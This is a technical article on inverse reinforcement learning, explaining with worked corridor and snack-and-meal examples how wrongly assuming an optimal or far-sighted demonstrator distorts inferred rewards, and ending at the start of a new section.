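# How a demonstrator's limited planning distorts the rewards inferred from behaviour

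## Inferring rewards from behaviour and the assumption of optimality

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of their behaviour, such as the routes a driver took or the treatments a doctor chose. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for the demonstrator, the person or agent who produced the behaviour. Researchers want the reward function, and not just a copy of the behaviour, because it can guide decisions in situations that the record does not contain. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that in the largest published application they know of, Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by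 16 to 24 percent. Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice".

Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires an assumption about how their wants lead to behaviour. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator plans optimally, perhaps with some random error. But people look only a few steps ahead, consider only some of their options, and settle for a plan that small changes fail to improve. A learner (the system that does the inferring) that ignores these limits will mistake the results of poor planning for preferences.

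### A small navigation task

A hungry person stands on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. There is a kiosk on square 1 and a canteen on square 5, and the walk ends at whichever the person reaches first. The person values a canteen meal at 10, a kiosk snack at 4 and walking at 0.

Each square is a state, and the actions are "left" and "right". The transitions give the probability of each next state after an action, and here every move succeeds. The reward function $R(s,a)$ is 10 for the step into square 5, 4 for the step into square 1, and 0 otherwise. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, here 0.9. Together these form a Markov decision process, the standard setting for IRL. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

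The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the value after the end of the walk is zero. From square 2, "left" is worth 4 straight away. "Right" leads to the canteen on the third step, after two steps of delay, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. An optimal planner goes right.

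### Running a planner backwards

The procedure that turned those rewards into "go right" is a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as

$$\pi = p(R),$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the policy. All the demonstrator's skill, bias and short-sightedness belong to $p$, and everything the demonstrator wants belongs to $R$. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from $R$ and looks for a good $\pi$. IRL starts from observations of $\pi$, assumes some $p$, and solves for $R$. The assumption has to come from somewhere, since, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove, behaviour alone does not fix the split between the two. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, found that with very few exceptions the existing work took demonstrators to be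 ideal or close to it.

That choice goes back to the start of the field. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". In the corridor, an optimal person who goes right shows only that 0.81 times the value of the meal is at least the value of the snack. Values of 10 and 4 satisfy this inequality, as do 1,000 and 4. Setting every value to zero also satisfies it, because then every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and they chose among the possible rewards with heuristics that favour those under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the largest margin.

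The assumption of strict optimality also works poorly when behaviour is inconsistent. If the person goes right on nine days and left on the tenth, the assumption allows only rewards that make the two directions exactly equal in value.

### Allowing for noise

The common repair is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible:

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

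The constant $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. On square 2, "right" is worth 8.1 and "left" is worth 4, so the person goes right with probability 0.98 if $\beta = 1$, 0.60 if $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.5 if $\beta = 0$. As $\beta$ grows, the policy approaches the optimal one. How often the person chooses each action is now evidence of how much better one action is, as well as which is better. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, going right nine times in ten suggests that "right" is worth about 2.2 more than "left".

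Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the version that Rawat and Rust set out, the person always chooses optimally, but part of the reward is visible only to that person and looks like noise to the observer. If this hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the result is exactly the Boltzmann formula.

An error in $\beta$ alone is fairly mild. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects the policy, so a learner that assumes half the correct $\beta$ can compensate by doubling every reward, which leaves all preferences unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point but adds that the rescaled reward must lie within the range the learner considers. The choice of $\beta$ still matters in practice. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026),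 most current Bayesian IRL methods need a designer to set $\beta$ by hand, and in that paper's small grid tests a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

Given a planner, inference is a matter of scoring candidate rewards by how probable they make the observed actions. The Bayesian form, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, gives a probability to every candidate:

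$$P(R\mid D) \propto P(R)\prod_t \pi_R(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $D$ is the record of states and actions, $P(R)$ the prior probability of a reward, and $\pi_R$ the policy that the assumed planner produces from $R$. The maximum-likelihood form keeps only the best-fitting candidate:

$$\hat R = \arg\max_R \sum_t \log \pi_R(a_t\mid s_t).$$

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the second form because it scales better to large problems. Both forms depend on the assumed planner through $\pi_R$, so if that planner is wrong, every score is wrong.

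### Why more data does not repair a wrong planner

Suppose the person in the corridor looks only two steps ahead. From square 2 the canteen is three steps away, so the person doesn't consider it and goes to the kiosk every day, despite still valuing the canteen meal at 10.

A learner watching this behaviour assumes the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, knows that the snack is worth 4, and starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the meal is worth 10 and that it is worth 2. If the meal were worth 10, a Boltzmann planner would go left with probability 0.016. If it were worth 2, a planner that stepped right would do best to turn back to the kiosk, so "right" would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24 and the probability of going left would be 0.68. Each trip to the kiosk therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the false hypothesis, that the meal is worth 2, by about 42. These odds exceed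 1,700 to one after two days and 200 billion to one after a week. Even a learner that considered every value from 0 to 20 would become sure that the meal is worth no more than about 4, because all values up to 4 make the trips to the kiosk equally probable and every higher value makes them less probable.

Statisticians call this misspecification: a difference between the process the learner assumes and the one that generated the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved under general conditions that the Bayesian estimate then concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a demonstrator with policy $\pi^*$, this divergence in a given state is

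$$\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_R(a\mid s)},$$

and the learner in effect averages it over the states the demonstrator visits. The winner is the reward that, fed through the wrong planner, best imitates the behaviour. Nothing in the criterion refers to what the demonstrator wants. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as observations accumulate. The effect of a misspecified model generally stays. Meanwhile the estimate grows narrower, and its stated margin of error no longer means what it would under a correct model.

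Steinhardt and Evans made the argument for IRL in a 2017 essay, using a procrastinator as their example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of $-1$, finishing gives her a reward $R$ that the learner must infer, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. An optimal planner would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about the task but leaves it to the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on her choices. The first assumed an optimal planner with an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After Alice had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to $R$ being less than 1, which would mean that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the only remaining explanation was that her choices were mostly noise. The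 second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice was a hyperbolic discounter, someone who overweights the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The first learner's free noise parameter therefore did not prevent the wrong inference during the six days, and it later corrected the error only by treating her choices as largely uninformative.

A misspecified learner may well infer a reward that looks sensible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) raises this possibility for drivers who do not notice everything on the road. In its simulated comparison, the standard learner was given the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars, and could add an invented bonus for driving over ice. It could therefore explain a driver's inattention as a preference for ice.

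### Planning limits, false beliefs and unusual preferences

Someone on square 2 who turns left may have stopped planning after two steps, may believe that the canteen has closed, or may like kiosk food. The first explanation is a computational limit, since the person knows the facts and prefers the canteen but does not plan far enough ahead. The second is a false belief about the world, which would lead even a perfect planner to turn left. The action accurately reflects the person's reward only in the third case.

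The right way to help depends on why the person went to the kiosk. A short-sighted planner would welcome being led to the canteen, a misinformed person needs only the opening hours, and someone who prefers the kiosk needs no help. Two changes to the setup could help tell them apart. A sign reading "canteen open" should change only the misinformed person's behaviour, and starting the walk on square 4, next to the canteen, should send the short-sighted person there.

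A single path often has several good explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The person may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the short route, may be choosing partly at random, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was shut.

The distinction between a preference and a planning defect is not always clear. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the canteen is worth 2.5 from square 2, and even a flawless planner turns left. Such steep discounting could be a preference for having things soon or a defect of planning. Which it is depends partly on what we count as the person's real interests, and we cannot settle that by observation.

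### Four measures of error

Experimenters compare planners by how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and they can measure this distance in several ways. After watching trips to the kiosk, the corridor learner does badly on three of the four measures below.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward, so lower is better. At even odds it is 0.69. It rises to 3.76 after one trip to the kiosk and 7.47 after two, so the learner would have done better to observe nothing. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses log loss as its main measure, and it uses simulated demonstrators because nobody can observe a real person's true reward. Asking people wouldn't solve this problem, since the experimenter would then need a theory of how their answers relate to their preferences.

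Hong and colleagues instead measure error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. If a meal's true reward is 10 and the learner infers 2, the error is 64. This measure penalises a harmless doubling of all rewards, which is one reason to prefer looser standards. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask only whether the two rewards have the same optimal policies, or whether they rank all policies in the same order.

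The third measure is return, the true reward a machine earns when it optimises the inferred reward. A robot that starts from square 2 and uses the learner's estimate goes to the kiosk for lunch and earns 4, when it could have earned 8.1. The shortfall of 4.1 is its regret. Return is the closest of the four measures to what users care about, but it depends on where the test takes place. From square 4, the same mistaken reward sends the robot back along the corridor to the kiosk, for a regret of 6.76, and if the kiosk is shut, the regret is zero. Hong and colleagues avoid return in their theory because some environments amplify even a small disagreement between rewards into a large loss.

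The last measure is accuracy in predicting actions, the only one available when the true reward is unknown. By this measure, the corridor learner looks excellent when the person is on square 2, because it predicts that the person will go left and the person always does. If the person is moved to square 4, the learner still assigns "left" a probability of 0.78, but the person walks into the canteen.

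Steinhardt and Evans give a starker case. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person loves boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal but gets small details of the plan wrong may score lower. The longer the plan, the less the final action counts in the average, so selecting models by accuracy can favour the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that a model with the right goal may predict finer details better, such as how the person goes about the work. But they point out that language models built on grammatical trees had performed worse than cruder word-sequence models, although linguists had good reason to think the trees were real. The analogy is loose, but it shows that a model with a truer structure need not predict better.

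Testing in new situations, such as offering a short cut to the goal and seeing who takes it, catches the corridor error and the boring-work error, but not every error. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking may be false even though it accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined circumstances.

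## Demonstrators who plan too few steps ahead

The person who stopped at the kiosk looked two steps ahead and never considered the canteen. This is usually called myopia. The term covers at least four ways of planning. Any of them can lead someone to stop at the kiosk, but that person wants the canteen meal under only some of them.

### Four kinds of myopia

The plainest kind is a cut-off. The demonstrator adds up the rewards of the next $h$ steps, ignores everything later, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans afresh from the new position. If $r_t$ is the reward received $t$ steps from now, the demonstrator maximises

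$$\sum_{t=1}^{h}\gamma^t r_t,$$

and $h$ is the planning depth. (Every reward here carries one more factor of $\gamma$ than in the corridor, where the first step was free of discounting. This shrinks all values alike.) Engineers build controllers this way on purpose, under the name receding-horizon control, because frequent replanning lets a machine adapt to changes. For a person with a cut-off, the distant meal is fully part of what they want. They just haven't looked far enough to find it.

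A chess player also stops searching after a few moves, but then judges how good the resulting position is. This is truncated search with a guessed value at the cut-off:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{h}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^h\,\hat V(s_h),$$

where $s_h$ is the state after $h$ steps and $\hat V$ is the guess about everything that follows. How much harm the short search does depends on the guess. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a planner of this kind to people crossing simulated roads. They show that if the values beyond the cut-off are exact, the expected advantage of one action over another is the same at every depth. The person still wants the distant reward, and any error in $\hat V$ belongs to the planner.

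A demonstrator with a low discount factor still considers every future reward, but gives distant ones less weight. Someone who takes the snack for this reason has considered the meal and judged it too far off. Unless the impatience is itself a planning defect, this person doesn't care enough about the meal to wait for it, and leading them to it would not help them.

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+\kappa t)$ instead of $\gamma^t$, where $\kappa$ sets the degree of impatience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research in which this curve describes people better than the exponential $\gamma^t$. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. A person may therefore prefer the meal at the canteen when both places are far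 away, but switch to the kiosk when they are next to it.

The weights on a reward at various distances show how much the planners differ:

| Planner | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9, no cut-off | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Discount factor 0.9, cut-off after 4 steps | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount factor 0.5, no cut-off | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
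| Hyperbolic, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Researchers often use a low discount factor to approximate a short planning depth. Kim and colleagues prove that it can't reproduce one exactly, because the discount weight $\gamma^t$ is positive at every distance $t$, while a cut-off gives zero weight to everything beyond it. For example, if the only reward on a street is a distant meal, a person with any positive discount factor will walk to it, but a person whose planning stops short of the meal has no reason to move.

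### A snack and a meal

Suppose a snack worth 1 lies two steps to the left of the start, and a meal worth $R = 10$ lies six steps to the right. The discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends at the first reward. At the start, the snack has a discounted value of 0.81 and the meal 5.31, so a full planner goes right. A demonstrator who sees four steps ahead finds only the snack and takes it.

A learner watching this knows the layout, the discount factor and the value of the snack, and assumes that the demonstrator plans optimally. It infers from the choice that $0.81 \ge 0.531R$, so the meal's value $R$ is at most 1.52. This limit doesn't depend on the meal's true value, so it would be the same for a meal worth 10,000. In general, if a reward lies $n$ steps further away than the one the demonstrator took, the learner concludes that it is worth at most $1/\gamma^n$ times as much.

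If the demonstrator instead starts two steps further right, the snack and the meal are both four steps away and in view. The demonstrator chooses the meal, so the learner infers that $R$ is at least 1. This is consistent with the learner's earlier conclusion, and together they place $R$ between 1 and 1.52. The true value lies outside this narrow range, but the learner can't detect the error from the data.

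Trying every other start on this line doesn't help. The demonstrator takes the snack when it starts one step right of the original start, which lowers the ceiling to 1.23, and takes the meal when it starts anywhere further right. A perfect planner with $R = 1.1$ would make the same moves.

Allowing for noise weakens the conclusion but does not reverse it. If we model each episode as one Boltzmann choice between the two destinations, with $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator with $R = 10$ would choose the snack in the first episode with probability 0.011, and one with $R = 1$ would choose it with probability 0.57. The first episode therefore favours $R = 1$ over $R = 10$ by about 52 to 1. The second favours $R = 10$, but only by 2 to 1, because a demonstrator with $R = 1$ would choose the meal half the time. Together, the two episodes still favour the false value, $R = 1$, by 26 to 1.

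A learner with the correct depth-4 model draws no conclusion about $R$ from the first episode, because the meal was out of view and so its value could not have affected the choice. The second episode favours $R = 10$ by the same 2 to 1. This learner infers less from the two episodes than one with the wrong model, but its inferences are correct.

Impatience could also explain the record. Someone who sees the whole line, values the meal at 10 and has a discount factor of 0.3 would make the recorded choice from every start. Two changes to the layout would separate the three explanations. If the snack is removed, the impatient person and the person with $R = 1.1$ both walk to the meal from the original start, while the person with a four-step view wanders. If the snack is one step away and the meal is two steps away in the other direction, the person with $R = 1.1$ takes the snack, and the other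 two take the meal. Noise would make the first test less reliable, because a meal six steps away is worth only 0.007 to the impatient person.

### Distant rewards and guesses

The most direct distortion, shown in the example, is that the learner underrates rewards the demonstrator could not see. The same error can also make the learner overrate the nearer reward. If the learner knows that the meal is worth 10 and has to infer the value of the snack, it will conclude from the first episode that the snack is worth at least 6.56. A helper relying on either estimate would stock up on snacks.

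A demonstrator's guesses about what lies beyond the planning cut-off produce a different error. For example, a driver reaches a fork between two one-way roads, each with a restaurant six steps along it. The left restaurant is worth 10 and the right one 4. The driver searches four steps ahead on each road, finds neither restaurant, and takes the right-hand road because it looks promising. The driver can't turn back, so eats at the right-hand restaurant. A learner that assumes full planning treats the driver's guess as evidence of reward and concludes that this restaurant is at least as good as the other.

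Knowing the planning depth is not enough to prevent this. One common method, adversarial IRL, trains a reward function against a second program that tries to imitate the demonstrator. It lets the learned reward include an extra term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a full horizon the term is harmless, because its contributions cancel and leave the optimal policy unchanged. Over $h$ steps, as Kim and colleagues point out, the cancellation leaves

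$$\gamma^h\Phi(s_h)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The second part is the same for every plan from $s_0$. The first has the same form as a guessed value at the cut-off, so the learner could include that guess in the reward it infers. Kim and colleagues therefore set $\Phi$ to zero and estimate the value beyond the cut-off separately for each planning depth.

In Kim and colleagues' two tasks with real behaviour, limiting the planning depth made little difference to the inferred reward. The rewards from the limited-depth learner and a standard one had an average correlation of about 0.75 for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and 0.86 for 47 people in a driving task. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly better. This doesn't show that either reward is right, and Kim and colleagues don't treat theirs as the true one. The tasks also aren't very similar to the snack and the meal, since much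 of what matters when crossing a road is close by.

### Changes of course

A short-sighted person may also start on a plan and abandon it. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising $-16$ and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home at any point gives 0. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three steps, the full plan is worth $-1-8+10=1$ before the person joins, which beats going home. After the person joins, exercising is the next step and gets the full weight of 1. The rest of the plan is now worth $-16+15=-1$, so going home looks better.

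What happens next depends on how the person deals with this conflict. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types:

- A resolute planner keeps to the original plan and exercises.
- A naive planner expects to keep to it, buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated planner foresees the change of mind and never buys the membership.

Sophisticated agents also behave in recognisable ways. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) mentions people who lock themselves into savings plans that are costly to change, or who clear distractions from their workplace so that they can't procrastinate later. Such people still favour the present and may still end up with a poor result.

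Exponential discounting never produces these reversals. Each step that passes divides the value of every option by the same $\gamma$, so their order stays the same. No other form of discounting has this property, a result that Skalse and Abate trace to Strotz in 1955. A cut-off therefore causes reversals too. For example, someone may sign up for a service because they foresee only its benefits, then cancel when a later bill comes within the cut-off.

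Suppose a learner assumes that the naive gym customer is a stable exponential discounter. The customer buys a membership and then goes home, which earns only the reward for buying. If this was the best available course, buying must be worth at least as much as going straight home, which earns 0. The learner therefore infers that buying has a reward of at least 0, when the true reward is $-1$, and concludes that the customer likes buying gym memberships, or at least doesn't mind paying for them. Because the customer never exercises, the learner mistakes buying, which was a means to exercising, for an end in itself.

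A learner that allows rewards only at destinations can't produce such an explanation. Suppose someone on the snack-and-meal line takes a step towards the meal, then turns round and walks to the snack. If the meal was the better choice at first, it is even better after that step, because it is now closer and the snack is further away. If the snack was better, the step only delayed reaching it. No positive value for the snack fits this walk. A Boltzmann learner can still attribute the detour to noise, as Steinhardt and Evans's first learner did with the procrastinator.

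Replanning can prevent an exact fit even when the demonstrator never visibly reverses direction. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, simulated a controller that planned ten steps, took one and planned again. One learner treated eight of its actions as a single eight-step plan. In such a plan, fewer steps remain after each action, so the best response to a given state changes. The real controller always planned ten steps ahead, so the learner could not fit its actions exactly.

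Jin and colleagues then tested how well the inferred objectives predicted the controller's actions at new states when it planned only four or two steps ahead. The single-plan learner had average errors of 0.33 with four steps and 0.79 with two, compared with 0.16 and 0.38 for a learner that modelled the replanning. With 5 percent noise in the observed actions, most of this difference disappeared (0.18 and 0.34 against 0.14 and 0.35). Even the better learner did not recover the objective exactly, and more data of the same kind would not have helped, because the objective had three unknown numbers and the behaviour at a fixed horizon depends on only two.

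### Inferring preferences from temptation

If changes of course come from hyperbolic discounting, a learner can put hyperbolic discounting into its model of the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for both naive and sophisticated people. In their model, someone evaluates an action $a$ at delay $d$ by

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+\kappa d}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

where $U$ is the undiscounted reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action that the person expects to take there. The two types differ only in $a'$. The naive person predicts a later choice as if it would still be $d+1$ steps away when the time comes. The sophisticated person predicts it with the delay reset to 0, which is how it will really look. Both choose their actual actions with $d=0$ and some Boltzmann noise.

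The setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, prefers the café and sets out on the shortest route to it, but the route passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets close she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she avoids the shop by taking the long route described earlier. Each place to eat gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is tempting now and less good afterwards.

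Under the standard assumption that Alice plans optimally, her path makes little sense whichever place she prefers. If she wanted the café, she should have gone there, and if she wanted doughnuts, the other branch was closer to where she started. From this one path, the model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the path is fairly precise evidence about both rewards. The café must be worth more to her than the doughnut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or she wouldn't have given in.

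Evans and colleagues then gave the model three episodes in which the same person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. That is close to even odds, and it rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The example shows that the more frequent choice need not be the preferred one, and that a learner can infer this from the routes.

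To check whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues showed people the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the person had full information and had seen two earlier trips to the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's, without that background. They gave false beliefs (she didn't know about the closer branch) or preferences (she likes the second branch better) as explanations more often than temptation, and the model's inferences followed the same pattern. In the last, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café.

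The agreement on explanations is good evidence that the model captures how people reason about each other. The 54 percent result adds little, since with 50 people it is statistically no different from an even split. None of the three experiments can show that the inferred preference is correct, because Alice and Beth are invented and have only the preferences the experimenters gave them. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

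Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as what the person wants, which favours the preferences the person has when planning from a distance. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* instead models a person as having a quick, impulsive system and a slower, deliberate one, each with its own reward function. The impulsive system assigns a reward of 1 to a doughnut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while the deliberate one assigns them $-1$ and 1. Overriding the impulse incurs a penalty of $\psi$ for each unit of the impulsive system's reward that is given up.

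For a snack to eat now, kale is worth $1-\psi$ and the doughnut $-1$, so the person chooses kale only if $\psi$ is at most 2. For a snack to eat tomorrow, both systems discount, the impulsive one more steeply, so the threshold rises. It is 3.3 if the discount factors are 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one. Someone with $\psi=3$ therefore eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow. The paper assumes that the deliberate system's reward is the true one, which provides a clear test of whether an intervention helps. By that test, ordinary IRL can recommend interventions that leave such a person worse off. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which someone who thinks that people are entitled to enjoy a doughnut will not accept.

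Even a learner with the right discount curve and unlimited data may not learn enough about a short-sighted person's rewards to know what a far-sighted helper should do for them. Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly every environment whose episodes have a limited length, each reward function has a counterpart under which a demonstrator with a given discount curve behaves identically, but which has different optimal policies for an exponential discounter. The exception is when both ways of discounting shrink a reward equally over the first step. The result covers a planning cut-off as well as hyperbolic discounting.

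### Several people with different horizons

Researchers can get more information by watching several people who want the same thing but look ahead by different amounts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. They model everyone as sharing one reward function, with a separate, unknown discount factor for each person.

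The snack-and-meal line shows the benefit. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0.9 and another 0.5, and both value the meal at 10. From the original start, the first goes to the meal, so $R$ is at least 1.52. The second takes the snack, so $R$ is at most 16. A learner that knows both discount factors can therefore place $R$ between 1.52 and 16. If it wrongly assumes 0.99 and 0.9, the same choices put $R$ between 1.04 and 1.52, which excludes the true value of 10 even though the learner is right about which person is more patient.

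Yao and colleagues analysed this problem for people whose choices follow a form of the Boltzmann model. Each person's probability of taking each action in each state gives the learner one equation. The unknowns are the shared reward of each state and, for every person, the value of each state. With $K$ people, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $K|A||S|$ equations and $(K+1)|S|$ unknowns, so each extra person adds more equations than unknowns. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, the equations may have no solution, which reveals that something is wrong. But they may instead have exactly one solution, up to an added constant, and that solution may be the wrong reward.

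In the simplest environment, with two people, every pair of discount factors tested had a unique reward function that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, but about 40 percent of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With three people, a search in steps of 0.01 found a fitting reward only at the true discount factors, in all three test environments. Such direct checks are valuable because, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), there has been little research on how sensitive IRL is to misspecification in general.

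They also built two algorithms that learn the reward and the discount factors together. A simple extension of Ng and Russell's method sometimes assigned several demonstrators the same discount factor, so they modified it to look for rewards under which the policies are clearly distinct. In the simplest environment, the modified method estimated the discount factors at about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but were not the true values. The inferred rewards still transferred well to similar tasks, with average errors of 0.04 or less in five of the six combinations of algorithm and environment and 0.21 in the sixth.

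These results rest on strong assumptions. The analysis treats each person's action probabilities as known, whereas a real learner has to estimate them from a limited record. It also assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so applying it to two doctors who differ in what they value as well as in how far ahead they look would give misleading results. The model represents myopia only through a discount factor.

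### When a short horizon helps the learner

A learner may also do better with a short horizon when the demonstrator is not short-sighted. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a demonstrator who plans optimally with discount factor $\gamma_0$. They find that a learner with little data often imitates this demonstrator better if it uses a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ smaller than $\gamma_0$.

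The reason is overfitting. A learner that has seen actions in only a few states uses the inferred reward to fill in the rest. The larger its discount factor, the more policies it can produce by adjusting the reward. Many of these fit the few observed actions, and most are wrong elsewhere. A small discount factor leaves fewer policies to choose from. Xu and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how much value is lost by following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

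$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

where $N$ is the number of observed actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ the number of policies that the learner can produce. The first term is the cost of inferring the reward from few data, and it grows with $\hat\gamma$. The second is the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$.

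The bound is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. With $\gamma_0=0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, no policy can lose more than 100, but the second term alone is 98 at $\hat\gamma=0.5$ and 90 at $\hat\gamma=0.9$. The factor in front of the square root rises from 8 to 200 between those two values and reaches 20,000 at $\hat\gamma=0.99$. The formula gives a reason why an intermediate value might be best, but the evidence that it is best comes from experiments.

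Xu and colleagues used two standard IRL methods on four kinds of grid world, all with a true discount factor of 0.99. They counted the states where the learned policy and the demonstrator chose different actions. With limited data, this count generally fell as $\hat\gamma$ rose, reached a minimum and then climbed steeply. The best $\hat\gamma$ was high with the least data, lower with a moderate amount and higher again with more. To choose $\hat\gamma$ from the data alone, they tried 20 random values on 80 percent of the data and kept the one that best predicted the other 20 percent. The chosen value had to be below 0.99 because all 20 candidates were, so the useful evidence is that it consistently gave fewer errors than 0.99.

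The short horizon here is a deliberate simplification that reduces the errors a learner makes when it has little data. A statistician might fit a straight line to five points for the same reason, without believing that the true relationship is straight. This isn't a reason to assume that demonstrators are short-sighted. In a model of a myopic person, the cut-off describes how far ahead that person plans, and it remains correct however much data the learner has.

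The two uses also have different effects on the reward. Suppose a far-sighted demonstrator on the snack-and-meal line goes right from the original start, and the learner plans with a discount factor of 0.5. Under that discount factor, going right is optimal only if the meal's reward $R$ satisfies $R/64 \ge 0.25$, so the learner infers that the meal is worth at least 16, when its true value is 10. As long as the learner keeps planning with 0.5, this exaggerated reward makes it act exactly as the demonstrator did. Xu and colleagues judge the learner only by its actions, so they would not count the exaggeration as an error, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much the demonstrator values the meal.

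When a demonstrator plans too few steps ahead, the aim is to infer the correct reward and then plan further ahead than the demonstrator did. A reward that works only with the learner's own short horizon doesn't serve that aim. A short horizon chosen for prediction accuracy also doesn't measure the demonstrator's foresight, since it may result from either the demonstrator's short-sightedness or the learner's lack of data.

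Some methods shorten the horizon only to save computation. In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner makes short plans from states along the demonstrated path and adjusts its estimate of the costs until those plans resemble what the demonstrator did next. The method assumes that the demonstrator is an expert who minimises the true cost, and only the learner uses a receding horizon.

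## Demonstrators who search only part of the options

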